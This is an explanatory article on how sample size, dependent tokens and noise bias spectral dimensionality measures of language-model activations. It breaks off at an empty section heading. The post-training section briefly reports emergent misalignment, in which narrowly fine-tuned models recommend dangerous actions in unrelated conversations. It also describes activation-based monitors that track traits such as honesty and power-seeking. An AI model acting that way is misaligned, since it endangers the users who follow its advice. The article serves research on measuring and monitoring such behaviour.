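# Finite-sample errors in spectral measures of AI model representations

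## What do spectral measures record, and why track them during training?

A spectral measure of a neural network's representations is a single number that summarises how the network's internal activity varies across inputs. Researchers compute it from the eigenvalues of the activity's covariance matrix, and most such measures indicate roughly how many independent directions the activity spreads over. Neuroscientists apply them to brain recordings. Machine-learning researchers apply them to image and language models, and treat a rise or fall in the number as evidence of what a stage of training has done. But the numbers always come from a finite sample of inputs, so they depend on the size and make-up of that sample as well as on the model.

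### From activations to a spectrum

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector of d numbers, called its activation. In Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096. To study a model, a researcher runs n inputs through it, reads one vector per input at a chosen layer, and stacks the vectors into a table with n rows and d columns, called the activation matrix.

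An example with four inputs and two dimensions shows the rest of the construction. Suppose the rows are (7, 5), (3, 1), (6, 2) and (4, 4). Their mean is (5, 3). Subtracting it from every row, which is called centring, leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The covariance matrix is a d-by-d table whose entry in row j and column k is the average, over inputs, of the product of the centred values in dimensions j and k. Here the diagonal entries, which are the variances of the two dimensions, are both 2.5. The off-diagonal entries are both 1.5, and because they are positive, the two dimensions tend to rise and fall together.

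Because of that correlation, the original axes describe the data poorly. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix give a better set of perpendicular axes, along which the data are uncorrelated. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. In the toy case, the variance is 4 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), which adds up to 5, the same total as the two original variances. The eigenvalues listed in descending order form the eigenspectrum. A real layer's eigenspectrum has thousands of entries, typically a few large ones and a long tail of small ones.

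The population eigenvalues come from the covariance over all inputs of interest, while the sample eigenvalues come from only the n inputs the researcher used. Most published values are naive estimates, which put the sample eigenvalues into a formula written for the population. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that small samples heavily bias these estimates.

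### Reducing the spectrum to one number

The participation ratio of a spectrum is the square of the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1, it is 8² / (16 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 64/22, or about 2.91. Chun and colleagues describe the ratio as a soft count. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it is exactly D. Adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes the ratio but raises the rank of the matrix to D + 1.

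The effective rank is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of their sum. Here the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, which add up to one as probabilities do. Their entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is 1.75 log 2, so the effective rank is 2 to the power 1.75, or about 3.36. Many papers call this quantity RankMe.

The stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, 8/4 = 2. The threshold rank is the number of leading directions needed to reach a fixed share of the variance. Three directions reach 87.5% in this example, so the 90% threshold rank is 4, while an 85% threshold would give 3. Some authors call this count "effective rank" too. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) applies a 90% threshold to embeddings (vectors that each represent a whole text) of metaphors written by language models,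 and finds that 60 to 110 components are needed.

The decay exponent α describes the shape of the spectrum and is not a count. It is found by fitting a curve in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i to the power −α, so a larger α means a steeper fall. For eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 1, a straight line fitted to their logarithms against the logarithms of their ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 gives α of about 1.08.

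Three of these measures belong to one family, which Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, sets out for psychologists. The Rényi entropy of order a is

H_a = log(Σ pᵢᵃ) / (1 − a).

At a = 2, the entropy becomes −log Σ pᵢ². Its exponential is 1/Σ pᵢ², which is the participation ratio when each share pᵢ is written as its eigenvalue divided by the total. At a = 1, the numerator and denominator are both zero, but differentiating each with respect to a gives the limit −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, so the exponential is the effective rank. As a goes to infinity, only the largest share matters, and the exponential tends to the stable rank. The entropy never increases with a, so the stable rank never exceeds the participation ratio, which never exceeds the effective rank.

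The order also determines how much small eigenvalues affect the measure. A direction with 1% of the variance adds a negligible 0.0001 to the sum of squares behind the participation ratio, but adds 0.046 to the Shannon entropy. The table shows the effect for three spectra: the example above, the same example with 100 extra eigenvalues of 0.01 each, and a spectrum of 4,096 eigenvalues in which the i-th is proportional to 1/i.

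| Measure | 4, 2, 1, 1 | With the faint tail | 1/i, 4,096 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2 | 2.25 | 8.9 |
| Participation ratio | 2.91 | 3.68 | 48 |
| Effective rank | 3.36 | 6.95 | 431 |
| 90% threshold rank | 4 | 14 | about 1,680 |

The tail holds a ninth of the variance, but it raises the participation ratio by about a quarter and more than doubles the effective rank. In the last column, one spectrum yields "dimensions" from 9 to 1,680, so a claim about how many dimensions a layer uses means little unless it names the measure. Chun and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that if the participation ratio is N, the top N directions usually explain 70–80% of the variance. That rule fails here, since the top 48 directions explain about half.

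The same pattern appears in real data. Del Giudice computed the measures for 30 personality scores from 617,180 respondents, enough to make sampling error almost irrelevant, and obtained an effective rank of 17.5, a participation ratio of 10.8 and a stable rank of 4.4. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained small language models with feed-forward layers (the blocks that process each token separately) of eight widths. Doubling the width multiplied the effective rank by roughly 1.8 to 2.1, depending on model size, and the participation ratio by only 1.3 to 1.5, with much noisier fits. How much of its extra width a layer appears to use therefore depends on how much the measure counts the tail of small eigenvalues.

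Some changes to the activations don't affect any of these measures. Multiplying every activation by ten multiplies every eigenvalue by a hundred but leaves their shares and the decay exponent unchanged. Rotating all the activations together also has no effect, so two models can have identical spectra while using entirely different directions. If the data are centred, adding the same vector to every activation changes nothing either. Spread and dimension can also rank the same data differently. Among the twelve metaphor topics of Schaeffer and colleagues, "time" was the least diverse by the distance between one model's answers, but the second most diverse by effective rank and the most diverse by participation ratio. Most answers were close to "time is a river", and the small variations around them were spread across many directions.

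### Why published values rarely compare

The entropy measure causes the most confusion because papers compute it from different quantities. The singular values of a centred activation matrix are, up to a constant, the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, defined their measure on the singular values of any matrix. For a covariance matrix, the singular values equal the eigenvalues, and the result is the effective rank as defined above. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, applied the same formula to the matrix of representations, so the entropy is computed from the square roots. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, also use the name "RankMe", but compute the entropy from the covariance eigenvalues.

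Taking square roots makes the shares more even, so the singular-value version is larger, or equal when all non-zero eigenvalues are equal. For eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 1 it gives 3.83 instead of 3.36. With the faint tail it gives 61 instead of 7, and for the 1/i spectrum about 3,140 instead of 431. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem with this inequality reversed. The proof rescales the eigenvalues and singular values so that each list sums to one, but still treats each eigenvalue as the square of its singular value, which is no longer true after rescaling. Below, "effective rank" means the eigenvalue version unless otherwise stated.

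Effective rank can be computed from singular values or from eigenvalues, and the choice changes how a reported figure should be read. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses singular values. It reports an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension for the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, and about 90% for the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Even a steep spectrum, with the i-th eigenvalue proportional to 1/i, has an effective rank of 77% of its 4,096 dimensions when computed from singular values, but 11% when computed from eigenvalues. The comparison between attention outputs and the residual stream is still valid because both figures use singular values, but the 90% figure does not show that variance is spread almost evenly across dimensions.

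Another choice is whether to centre the features by subtracting their mean. Li and colleagues assume centred features. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) defines the covariance without subtracting the mean, and Skean and colleagues also use the raw products of activations. In the toy case above, the centred data have a participation ratio of 1.47. Without centring, the eigenvalues are 37.8 and 1.2, and the ratio drops to 1.06. The ratio then depends mostly on the size of the mean, which has nothing to do with how inputs differ.

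Researchers also differ in what each row of the matrix represents. Li and colleagues use the last token of each sequence, because the model predicts the next word from it. Jha and Reagen use every token in a batch. Skean and colleagues compute two entropies that are not interchangeable. The first is computed over the tokens in a single prompt and measures variety within a text. The second is computed over the averages of many prompts and measures variety between texts.

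Spectral measures also depend on the layer and the inputs. Li and colleagues measure the last layer on 15,000 web-text sequences, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly measure a middle layer on 10 million tokens, after dropping vectors of extreme length. Skean and colleagues find that models trained to predict the next token have a pronounced dip in entropy at mid-depth, so measuring at a different layer can look like a change in the model. Formatting further complicates comparisons across training stages, because chat models take input wrapped in markers that the base model was not trained on. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) points out that running the chat model with the markers and the base model on raw text mixes the effect of training with the effect of formatting.

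### The training stages under study

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn that model into a usable assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of learning on a curated set of instructions and example answers, raising the probability of each answer given its instruction.

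Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a form of preference training in which each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. It scores each answer by the log of the ratio between its probability under the model and its probability under a frozen reference copy. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own answers, rewarding those that pass an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct or a program passes its tests.

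Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) carries out such training with fewer trainable parameters. It freezes each chosen weight matrix and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. The rank limits the change to the weights, but the resulting activations can vary in many more directions.

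Safety fine-tuning uses SFT or preference training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. To study its effect, researchers often subtract each input's activations before training from its activations after training, then compute the spectrum of the resulting shift matrix. A low effective rank suggests that training moved the activations along only a few directions.

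Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. Models fine-tuned on insecure code or harmful medical advice also recommend dangerous actions in unrelated conversations, as Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) summarise the finding in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*.

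### The appeal of a cheap number

Emergent misalignment shows why people who monitor training want a signal from inside the model. The training loss largely fails to reveal the problem because it measures how well the model fits its fine-tuning data, and a model can fit bad medical advice well. Behavioural tests detect the problem, but they are slow. Nghiem and colleagues had each saved checkpoint answer test questions and had another model, GPT-4o, grade the answers. Their main experiments saved 13 checkpoints in each of 84 runs, which meant 1,092 rounds of testing. Reading activations took only 115 neutral prompts per checkpoint, without generating text or grading answers.

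Their own monitor tracks the average activation along seven directions chosen in advance, such as honesty and power-seeking. Spectral measures could be more general because they require no prior idea of what might go wrong. They also need no labels, which first made them popular for judging image models. Ghosh and colleagues found that networks with a decay exponent close to 1, a value neuroscientists had seen in the visual cortex of mice, tended to do better on new tasks. Garrido and colleagues compared 110 image models and used their measure to choose training settings that performed almost as well as those chosen with labels.

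For language models, the main argument for tracking spectral measures during training is that the geometry of the representations can change in ways the loss does not show. Li and colleagues report that during pretraining the loss falls steadily while the effective rank collapses, expands two- to threefold and then contracts. They also tested whether the small eigenvalues matter. On SciQ, a set of science questions with four options each, the one-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 84%. It scored 22%, about the level of guessing, when only the ten leading directions of its activations were kept, and 85% when only those ten were removed. This is a good reason to prefer a measure that includes the small eigenvalues, but weaker evidence that a change in the measure signals a change in ability, and Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

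Garrido and colleagues caution that rank should be compared only between runs of the same training method, because rank is not the only thing that affects performance. Even within one method, they found that a high rank was necessary for good performance but not sufficient. Comparing a model after SFT with the same model after RLVR involves two methods, so their validation does not cover it.

Li and colleagues estimate that spectral measures need around 10,000 samples, far more than the 115 prompts that suffice for an average. With 115 prompts and centred data, at most 114 eigenvalues are nonzero, so the effective rank cannot exceed 114 whatever the model does. The effective rank may change between two readings because training reorganised the model's representations, or because the prompts, their formatting or a few unusual tokens differ.

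## How does a small sample change the measured dimension?

If a model's activations had the same variance in every direction, all the population eigenvalues would be equal. A researcher who sampled n inputs would still find some large eigenvalues and some small ones, and would therefore underestimate the number of directions the activity occupied. A small sample lowers measures of dimension in this way even when the inputs are representative and free of noise.

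### Why equal eigenvalues spread out

A two-dimensional example shows the cause. Suppose both dimensions have a population variance of 1 and their population covariance is zero. In a finite sample, the covariance is almost never exactly zero. If it is r, and both sample variances are 1, the sample eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r. A chance correlation of either sign therefore pushes the eigenvalues apart, so averaging over many samples doesn't remove the error.

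With d dimensions, there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs of dimensions. The chance covariance of each pair is small, around 1/√n for n inputs, but the number of pairs grows with the square of d. Together, these covariances spread the sample eigenvalues around their mean of 1, with a variance of about d/n, which is the aspect ratio q. A thousand inputs are therefore plenty for ten dimensions, where q is 0.01, but far too few for 4,096 dimensions, where q is about 4.1.

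The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the whole distribution. If every population eigenvalue equals σ², and n and d grow together with q fixed, the histogram of sample eigenvalues approaches the density

f(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2π q σ² x), for x between a = σ²(1 − √q)² and b = σ²(1 + √q)².

When q is above 1, a share 1 − 1/q of the eigenvalues is exactly zero, because n inputs cannot span more than n directions. With d = 4,096, σ² = 1 and 10,000 inputs, √q is 0.64 and the edges are 0.13 and 2.69, so the largest sample eigenvalue is about 20 times the smallest. With only 1,000 inputs, 3,096 eigenvalues are zero and the rest lie between 1.05 and 9.14.

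The law doesn't require Gaussian data. Ledoit and Wolf (2013), in *Spectrum Estimation*, assume that each row is a vector of independent random numbers with a finite fourth moment, multiplied by the square root of the population covariance, and that the rows are independent of each other. The moment condition rules out very heavy tails. Their version also covers unequal population eigenvalues, for which the density usually has no simple formula. Instead, let m(z) be the average of 1/(λ − z) over the sample eigenvalues λ, where z is a complex number. In the limit, m solves

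m = the average of 1 / (τ(1 − q − q z m) − z) over the population eigenvalues τ.

Solving this equation numerically for many values of z gives the density. The population eigenvalues and the aspect ratio therefore determine the distribution of the sample eigenvalues.

Ledoit and Wolf prove that the mean squared gap between the individual sample eigenvalues and their predicted values also tends to zero. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, use the same theory for brain recordings that capture only some neurons, and note that an eigenvalue's fluctuations around its predicted value shrink as the matrix grows. A second random sample of the same size will therefore give nearly the same distorted spectrum, so close agreement between repeated samples is not evidence that the measured dimension is right.

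### The bias in the participation ratio

A short calculation gives the size of the error in the participation ratio. Here C is the population covariance matrix, S is the sample covariance matrix, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace of C equals the sum of its eigenvalues, and the trace of C² equals the sum of their squares. The true participation ratio is therefore D = (tr C)² / tr C², and the naive estimate is (tr S)² / tr S².

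Assume that the activations x₁, …, xₙ are independent Gaussian vectors with mean zero. Then S is the average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, and multiplying it by itself gives

tr S² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ (xᵢ · xⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all n² ordered pairs of inputs. In n(n − 1) of these pairs the inputs differ, and the expected squared dot product is tr C². In the remaining n pairs an input meets itself. The dot product is then the vector's squared length, and its expected square is (tr C)² + 2 tr C². Adding up and dividing by n² gives

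E[tr S²] = (1 + 1/n) tr C² + (1/n)(tr C)².

Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009), in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, use this identity to build better covariance estimates. They pair it with a second one, E[(tr S)²] = (tr C)² + (2/n) tr C², whose correction is negligible when n and D are large. Dividing one expectation by the other leaves

1/naive ≈ 1/D + 1/n, or equivalently naive ≈ nD / (n + D).

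The extra 1/n comes from pairing each input with itself. The quantity 1/D measures how much two different inputs overlap on average, and this overlap is small in a high-dimensional representation. But every input overlaps completely with itself in any model, and these self-pairs are a large share of all pairs in a small sample. Subtracting the sample mean changes n to n − 1 in the formula, which hardly matters here.

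Chun and colleagues reach the same law without assuming Gaussian data. They add a term for experiments that record only some of the neurons:

1/naive ≈ 1/D + 1/n + 1/(number of neurons recorded).

The law is similar to the rule for electrical resistors in parallel, where the smallest resistance has the most influence on the total. It assumes that D, n and the number of neurons are all large, that all rows have about the same length, and that all columns do too. Rows of very unequal length reduce the effective n. In one simulation with a true dimension of 50, 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the law predicts a naive estimate of about 29, before any noise is added.

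A researcher studying a language model can read all d dimensions, so the neuron term drops out. Chun and colleagues checked this on the last layer of a Llama 3 model. Correcting only for the sampling of neurons left the estimate as poor as the naive one, while correcting only for the sampling of inputs worked as well as correcting for both.

### What the bias does to comparisons

The table applies the law to three true values. Each entry is the naive participation ratio that a researcher would expect to compute.

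| Inputs (n) | True value 50 | True value 300 | True value 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 35 | 83 | 97 |
| 200 | 40 | 120 | 150 |
| 400 | 44 | 171 | 240 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 231 | 375 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 291 | 566 |

With 200 inputs, a model whose true dimension doubles from 300 to 600 appears to go from 120 to 150, a rise of 25%. Even an infinite true dimension would be measured as only 200. Under the law, when the true dimension D changes by a small percentage, the measured percentage change is smaller by a factor of n/(n + D), which is 0.4 at n = 200 and D = 300. A true fall of 10% would look like a fall of about 4%, which a researcher could easily dismiss as noise.

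Changing n produces the opposite mistake, which is an apparent change in dimension when the model has not changed. If the true value stays at 300 and the sample grows from 200 to 400 inputs, the estimate rises from 120 to 171, or 43%. Two papers that measure the same checkpoint with different numbers of prompts are therefore likely to report different estimates. Estimates within a single paper are also likely to be inconsistent if it loses some prompts at one training stage, for example by discarding answers that are too short.

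Keeping the error below 10% takes about nine inputs per true dimension, and keeping it below 5% takes about nineteen. For a true value of 300, that is 2,700 and 5,700 inputs. A true value of 20 needs only 180 inputs to keep the error below 10%, so small samples distort the estimate less when a few directions hold most of the variance. However, a low estimate from a small sample could reflect either a low true value or too few inputs. With 115 inputs, an estimate of 83 corresponds to a true value of about 300 and an estimate of 97 to about 600, so in this range a small error in the estimate greatly changes the inferred true value.

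A small sample distorts the values of participation ratios more than their order. At a fixed n, the expression nD/(n + D) always rises with D, so the model with the larger true participation ratio should also have the larger estimate. This holds on average, for rows of similar length, and only if the gap between the estimates exceeds their sampling fluctuations. Chun and colleagues found this pattern in their Llama 3 test when they measured each layer with about 48 sentences per language, a tenth of their 483. The naive estimates were far too low and lost the finer differences between layers, but they still showed the dimension rising towards the middle layers and then falling. A researcher can thus use a fixed, modest sample to find which layer has the highest participation ratio, but not to report how much higher it is.

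### The bias in the effective rank

The effective rank has a similar bias, and the formula for it comes from quantum physics. Page (1993), in *Average Entropy of a Subsystem*, asked how much entropy one part of a random quantum system has on average. The answer depends on the eigenvalues of a random matrix that, once rescaled to sum to one, behave like the sample eigenvalues of data with equal variance in every direction. Let m be the smaller of n and d, and M the larger. For large sizes, Page found

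mean entropy ≈ ln m − m/(2M), so that effective rank ≈ m × e^(−m/(2M)).

The entropy of m eigenvalues is at most ln m, which they reach only if all are equal. The Marchenko–Pastur spread of the sample eigenvalues lowers the entropy below this maximum. If x is a sample eigenvalue divided by the average of the m eigenvalues, the entropy is ln m minus the mean of x ln x. Near x = 1, x ln x is roughly (x − 1) + (x − 1)²/2. The mean of x − 1 is zero and its variance is m/M, so the loss is about m/(2M). Page's full integral gives exactly m/(2M) for large matrices. Page also conjectured an exact formula for finite sizes, which a later letter, also titled *Average Entropy of a Subsystem*, proved.

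The large-size result for quantum states, which involve complex numbers, carries over to real-valued activations because the limiting eigenvalue density is the same. *Extreme Eigenvalues of Wishart Matrices* (2010) notes that the average entropy is also near its maximum in the real case, and *Entanglement in random pure states* (2011) gives a formula for the average that covers both the real and complex cases.

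For d = 4,096 and n = 1,000, m/(2M) is 0.122, and the effective rank is about 885 and the participation ratio about 804, though the true value is 4,096. Page quotes a result Lubkin published in 1978 that the expected sum of squared shares is (m + M)/(mM + 1), and its inverse is also about 804. At this sample size both measures depend mostly on n, so doubling the true dimension to 8,192 would raise the effective rank only to about 941 and the participation ratio to 891.

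In these examples the participation ratio shrinks more than the effective rank. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2023) show in *Average Rényi Entropy of a Subsystem in Random Pure State* that, when M is large, the average Rényi entropy of order a falls short of ln m by about am/(2M). The participation ratio, of order 2, therefore shrinks about twice as much on a logarithmic scale as the effective rank, of order 1. With M = 10,000 inputs and m = 4,096 equal directions, the participation ratio is about 2,910 and the effective rank about 3,340.

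Real spectra are far from flat, and for them the effective rank usually falls by a larger fraction than the participation ratio, the reverse of the flat case. For the earlier spectrum of 4,096 eigenvalues proportional to 1/i, using 200 inputs lowers the participation ratio from 48 to about 39, a loss of a fifth, and the effective rank from 431 to below 200, a loss of more than half. A small sample estimates the large eigenvalues fairly well, but 200 inputs cannot separate the thousands of directions with small eigenvalues that count towards the effective rank.

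This sensitivity to the tail can even reverse the order of two models' effective ranks. If model A spreads its variance evenly over 300 directions, and model B puts half of its variance evenly into 10 directions and the other half evenly into 4,000, their true effective ranks are 300 and 400. With 200 inputs, Page's formula gives about 143 for model A. In model B, the sample merges the 4,000 weak directions into about 190 nearly equal ones, and the measured effective rank drops to about 80, little more than half of model A's. A fixed n tends to preserve the order of effective ranks when the spectra have similar shapes, but a training stage that spreads the tail over more directions while concentrating variance in the top few could raise the true value and lower the measured one.

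### Threshold ranks and the ceiling

The number of nonzero sample eigenvalues quickly limits threshold ranks. This number is at most the smaller of n and d, or of n − 1 and d after centring. For 4,096 directions with equal variance, the true 95% threshold rank is 3,892. With 1,000 inputs, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that the leading 862 directions contain 95% of the sample variance.

Those 862 directions hold only 862/4,096, or 21%, of the variance of new inputs, not 95%, because every direction has the same population variance. Ledoit and Wolf show that, in general, the population variance explained by a sample principal component equals neither its sample eigenvalue nor the corresponding population eigenvalue. The leading sample directions explain so much of the sample variance partly because they were fitted to these particular inputs.

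*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports 95% threshold ranks of about 96, 100 and 107 for three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 200 text prefixes for each. The spectra come from gradients instead of activations, but the number of prefixes still limits the rank to 200. All three values are near half of that limit, and the leading 128 directions from one half of the prefixes did not reliably match those from the other half. The paper therefore calls the values sample ranks and does not treat them as properties of the models.

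*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* checked for a ceiling by varying n for the shift matrix between base and chat models, with the chat formatting matched. At a middle layer of Llama, the 95% threshold rank was 9 with 50 inputs, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200. For Gemma, the values were 12, 22 and 24. The ranks nearly doubled from 50 to 100 inputs, so 50 were too few. They then levelled off, which supports the paper's view that the sample size doesn't set the final values. But these figures come from uncentred data, in which one shared mean shift accounts for much of the total. With the same 200 inputs, centring raises the average rank across layers to between 76 and 80, out of a possible 199. These ranks are large enough for the sample size to matter, but the paper doesn't report how they change with n.

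Bootstrapping, a common way to compute error bars, makes the bias worse. It draws n inputs with replacement from the original n, so some inputs are repeated and only about 63% appear at all. Repeated inputs overlap completely, just as self-pairs do. In the same paper, the full sample gave a rank of 17 at the middle layer of Llama, while 95% of the resamples gave ranks between 13 and 16. At one layer of Qwen, the full sample gave 49 and the resamples gave 34 to 38. For the participation ratio, resampling adds another 1/n to the reciprocal of the estimate. With a true value of 300 and 200 inputs, the original estimate is 120 and the resamples centre on about 75. The resulting interval is narrow and lies further from the true value than the original estimate does.

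*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) computes an effective rank within each batch, treating tokens as rows, and averages the results. Averaging reduces random variation, but each batch's effective rank still can't exceed its number of tokens. For example, if the true participation ratio is 300, averaging over 100 batches of 200 independent inputs would give about 120, while pooling the 20,000 inputs into one matrix would give 296.

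### Tokens from one text are not independent samples

The bias law and the Marchenko–Pastur law both assume that rows are independent. Taking a row from every token yields hundreds of thousands of rows from a few hundred documents, but those rows are not independent. Tokens in one document share a topic, a language and a style, and the model computes each token's activation partly from the tokens before it. Activations from the same document are therefore more alike than activations from different documents.

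A simple model shows how much this costs. Suppose a sample has n tokens, with L from each text, and each activation is the sum of a part common to the whole text and a part specific to the token. Let s be the share of the variance that comes from the common part. For two tokens from the same text, the expected squared dot product is then about s²(tr C)², which is usually much larger than tr C². Each token has L − 1 such partners, so the 1/n in the bias law becomes (1 + (L − 1)s²)/n. The sample behaves as if it contained only

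n / (1 + (L − 1)s²)

independent inputs. Take 100 texts of 100 tokens each, or 10,000 rows. If the common part holds 30% of the variance, they are worth about 1,010 independent inputs. If it holds half, they are worth about 390, and a true participation ratio of 300 comes out at 169 instead of 291. Taking 1,000 tokens from each text would multiply the rows by ten but raise the effective number only from about 390 to 400. Adding more texts is the only way to go much further.

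*Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (2025) measures the effective rank across the tokens of a single text to see how similar the tokens become as they pass through a model. It finds a lower effective rank in texts rewritten to put the important words at the beginning or the end than in the originals. Each token is one row of the data, so a 50-token passage cannot have an effective rank above 50, and such comparisons are only safe between texts of equal length.

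Using one row per text avoids the dependence between tokens. In their Llama 3 test, Chun and colleagues used only the last token of each sentence because the sentences had different lengths. They also measured each language separately, so translations of the same sentence were not counted as new inputs in one matrix. Prompts can also depend on each other. Two hundred requests built from ten templates, or twenty answers sampled for each of ten questions, produce 200 rows but may provide little more information about the spectrum than a few dozen unrelated prompts.

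## What does noise add, and when does it hide a real signal?

A language model that reads the same text twice computes the same activations, apart from rounding errors. What counts as noise therefore depends on what a researcher treats as a repeat of the same measurement. Neuroscientists make this choice explicitly. *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* (Kay, Prince and colleagues, 2025) defines the signal as the average response to a stimulus over infinitely many repeats, and the noise as the variation around that average.

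### Sources of noise in a deterministic network

One source of noise is the choice of contexts. To study how a model represents the word "river", a researcher averages its activations across many sentences. The activations vary from sentence to sentence, and this variation is noise if the researcher is studying the word itself, but signal if they are studying how the model uses context. Random sampling also adds noise when the activations come from the model's own answers. If the model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, the same prompt can produce different text, and therefore different activations, each time.

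Rounding usually adds much less noise. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so rounding adds a variance of about 0.5²/12, or 0.02. That is negligible for a dimension with a variance of 50, but it is 2% of the variance for a dimension whose values stay close to 100 with a variance of 1.

A new random seed produces a new model. The seed adds no variance to a single activation matrix but changes the whole spectrum, so it matters when researchers compare training runs. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained the GPT-2 small architecture (768 dimensions) eight times, changing only the initial weights and the data order. In the five runs that converged, the participation ratio averaged over the first five layers ranged from 98 to 107, so a gap of eight between two training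 recipes could come from the seed alone.

Other measurements also vary with the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variance in benchmark scores between repeated runs of one fine-tuning recipe was about twice the sampling variance that error bars usually show. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits 34 metrics for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into simpler features. For two of these metrics, differences between autoencoder designs explained only 9% and 10% of the variance in scores, and most of the rest came from the seed and the choice of checkpoint.

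### How noise raises the dimension

The covariance of noisy measurements is the covariance of the signal plus the average covariance of the noise. *ePCA* (Liu, Dobriban and Singer, 2017) derives this from the law of total covariance for noisy images and genetic data. The result requires only that the noise averages to zero for each input. Isotropic noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, so it adds σ² (which statisticians call a ridge) to every population eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

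The effect on the participation ratio follows directly. Let D be the ratio for the signal alone, and r the total noise variance divided by the total signal variance. Adding the ridge to each eigenvalue gives

noisy participation ratio = (1 + r)² / (1/D + (2r + r²)/d).

When D is far smaller than d, this is close to (1 + r)²D. Noise with a quarter of the signal's variance then raises the participation ratio by about 56%.

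The table shows population values for a signal with ten equal directions in d = 4,096 dimensions, so no sampling error is involved.

| Noise as a share of signal variance | Participation ratio | Effective rank | 95% threshold rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 11.0 | 16 | 10 |
| 25% | 15.6 | 55 | 3,072 |
| 100% | 39.7 | 401 | 3,687 |

In the 25% row, each noise direction has less than a thousandth of the variance of a signal direction. But the 4,086 noise directions together hold a fifth of the total variance, and this multiplies the effective rank by more than five. The threshold rank doesn't change until the noise holds more than 5% of the total variance. It then jumps into the thousands, because the count has to include most of the noise directions to reach 95%.

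Noise and small samples therefore push the participation ratio in opposite directions, and the two errors can cancel. For a true ratio of 300 and 25% noise, the noisy population value is 450. By the bias law for small samples, 200 inputs would give about 139, 900 inputs would give 300, and 10,000 inputs would give 431. The estimate at 900 inputs matches the true ratio only because the errors happen to cancel at that sample size. Collecting more inputs removes the sampling error but not the error from noise, so the estimate approaches 450.

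Oskin describes both biases in one metric. To measure how a layer represents different tokens, Oskin averaged each token's activation over several contexts and computed the participation ratio across tokens. Averaging over k contexts leaves a ridge equal to the within-token variance divided by k. That variance differed 700-fold between the eight seeds, and Oskin notes that better models tend to have more of it. Uncorrected noise would therefore exaggerate the dimension most in the better models, which the measure is supposed to distinguish.

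In this case, the noise mattered little. Oskin recomputed the ratio from two separate halves of the contexts, which cancels the ridge on average, and no seed's ratio changed by as much as one unit. For a converged seed with a ratio near 100, this implies that the remaining noise was less than about 0.6% of the signal variance, so the 700-fold range covered only very small quantities. The comparison does not remove the bias from using a limited number of tokens, because both halves contain the same tokens.

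Noise that isn't isotropic can lower the dimension instead. In the example with ten equal directions, suppose the 25% noise all lies along one of the signal directions. The participation ratio then drops from 10 to about 7.4. The structure of such noise can survive averaging over repeats. Kay and colleagues simulated two neurons with correlated noise but uncorrelated signals, and the averaged responses were still correlated after 40 repeats per stimulus, though less strongly than after four. When they removed the signal entirely, the noise alone still produced a pattern in the averages.

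Noise in the training data can also change what a network learns, and this effect is real rather than a measurement error. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trains small transformers at several noise levels. Up to a level of 0.05, the variance is spread over directions almost as it is without noise, but from 0.1 upwards it takes more and more dimensions to account for most of it. Removing a ridge from these activations would not recover the noise-free result, because the networks are different.

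### When a real direction disappears

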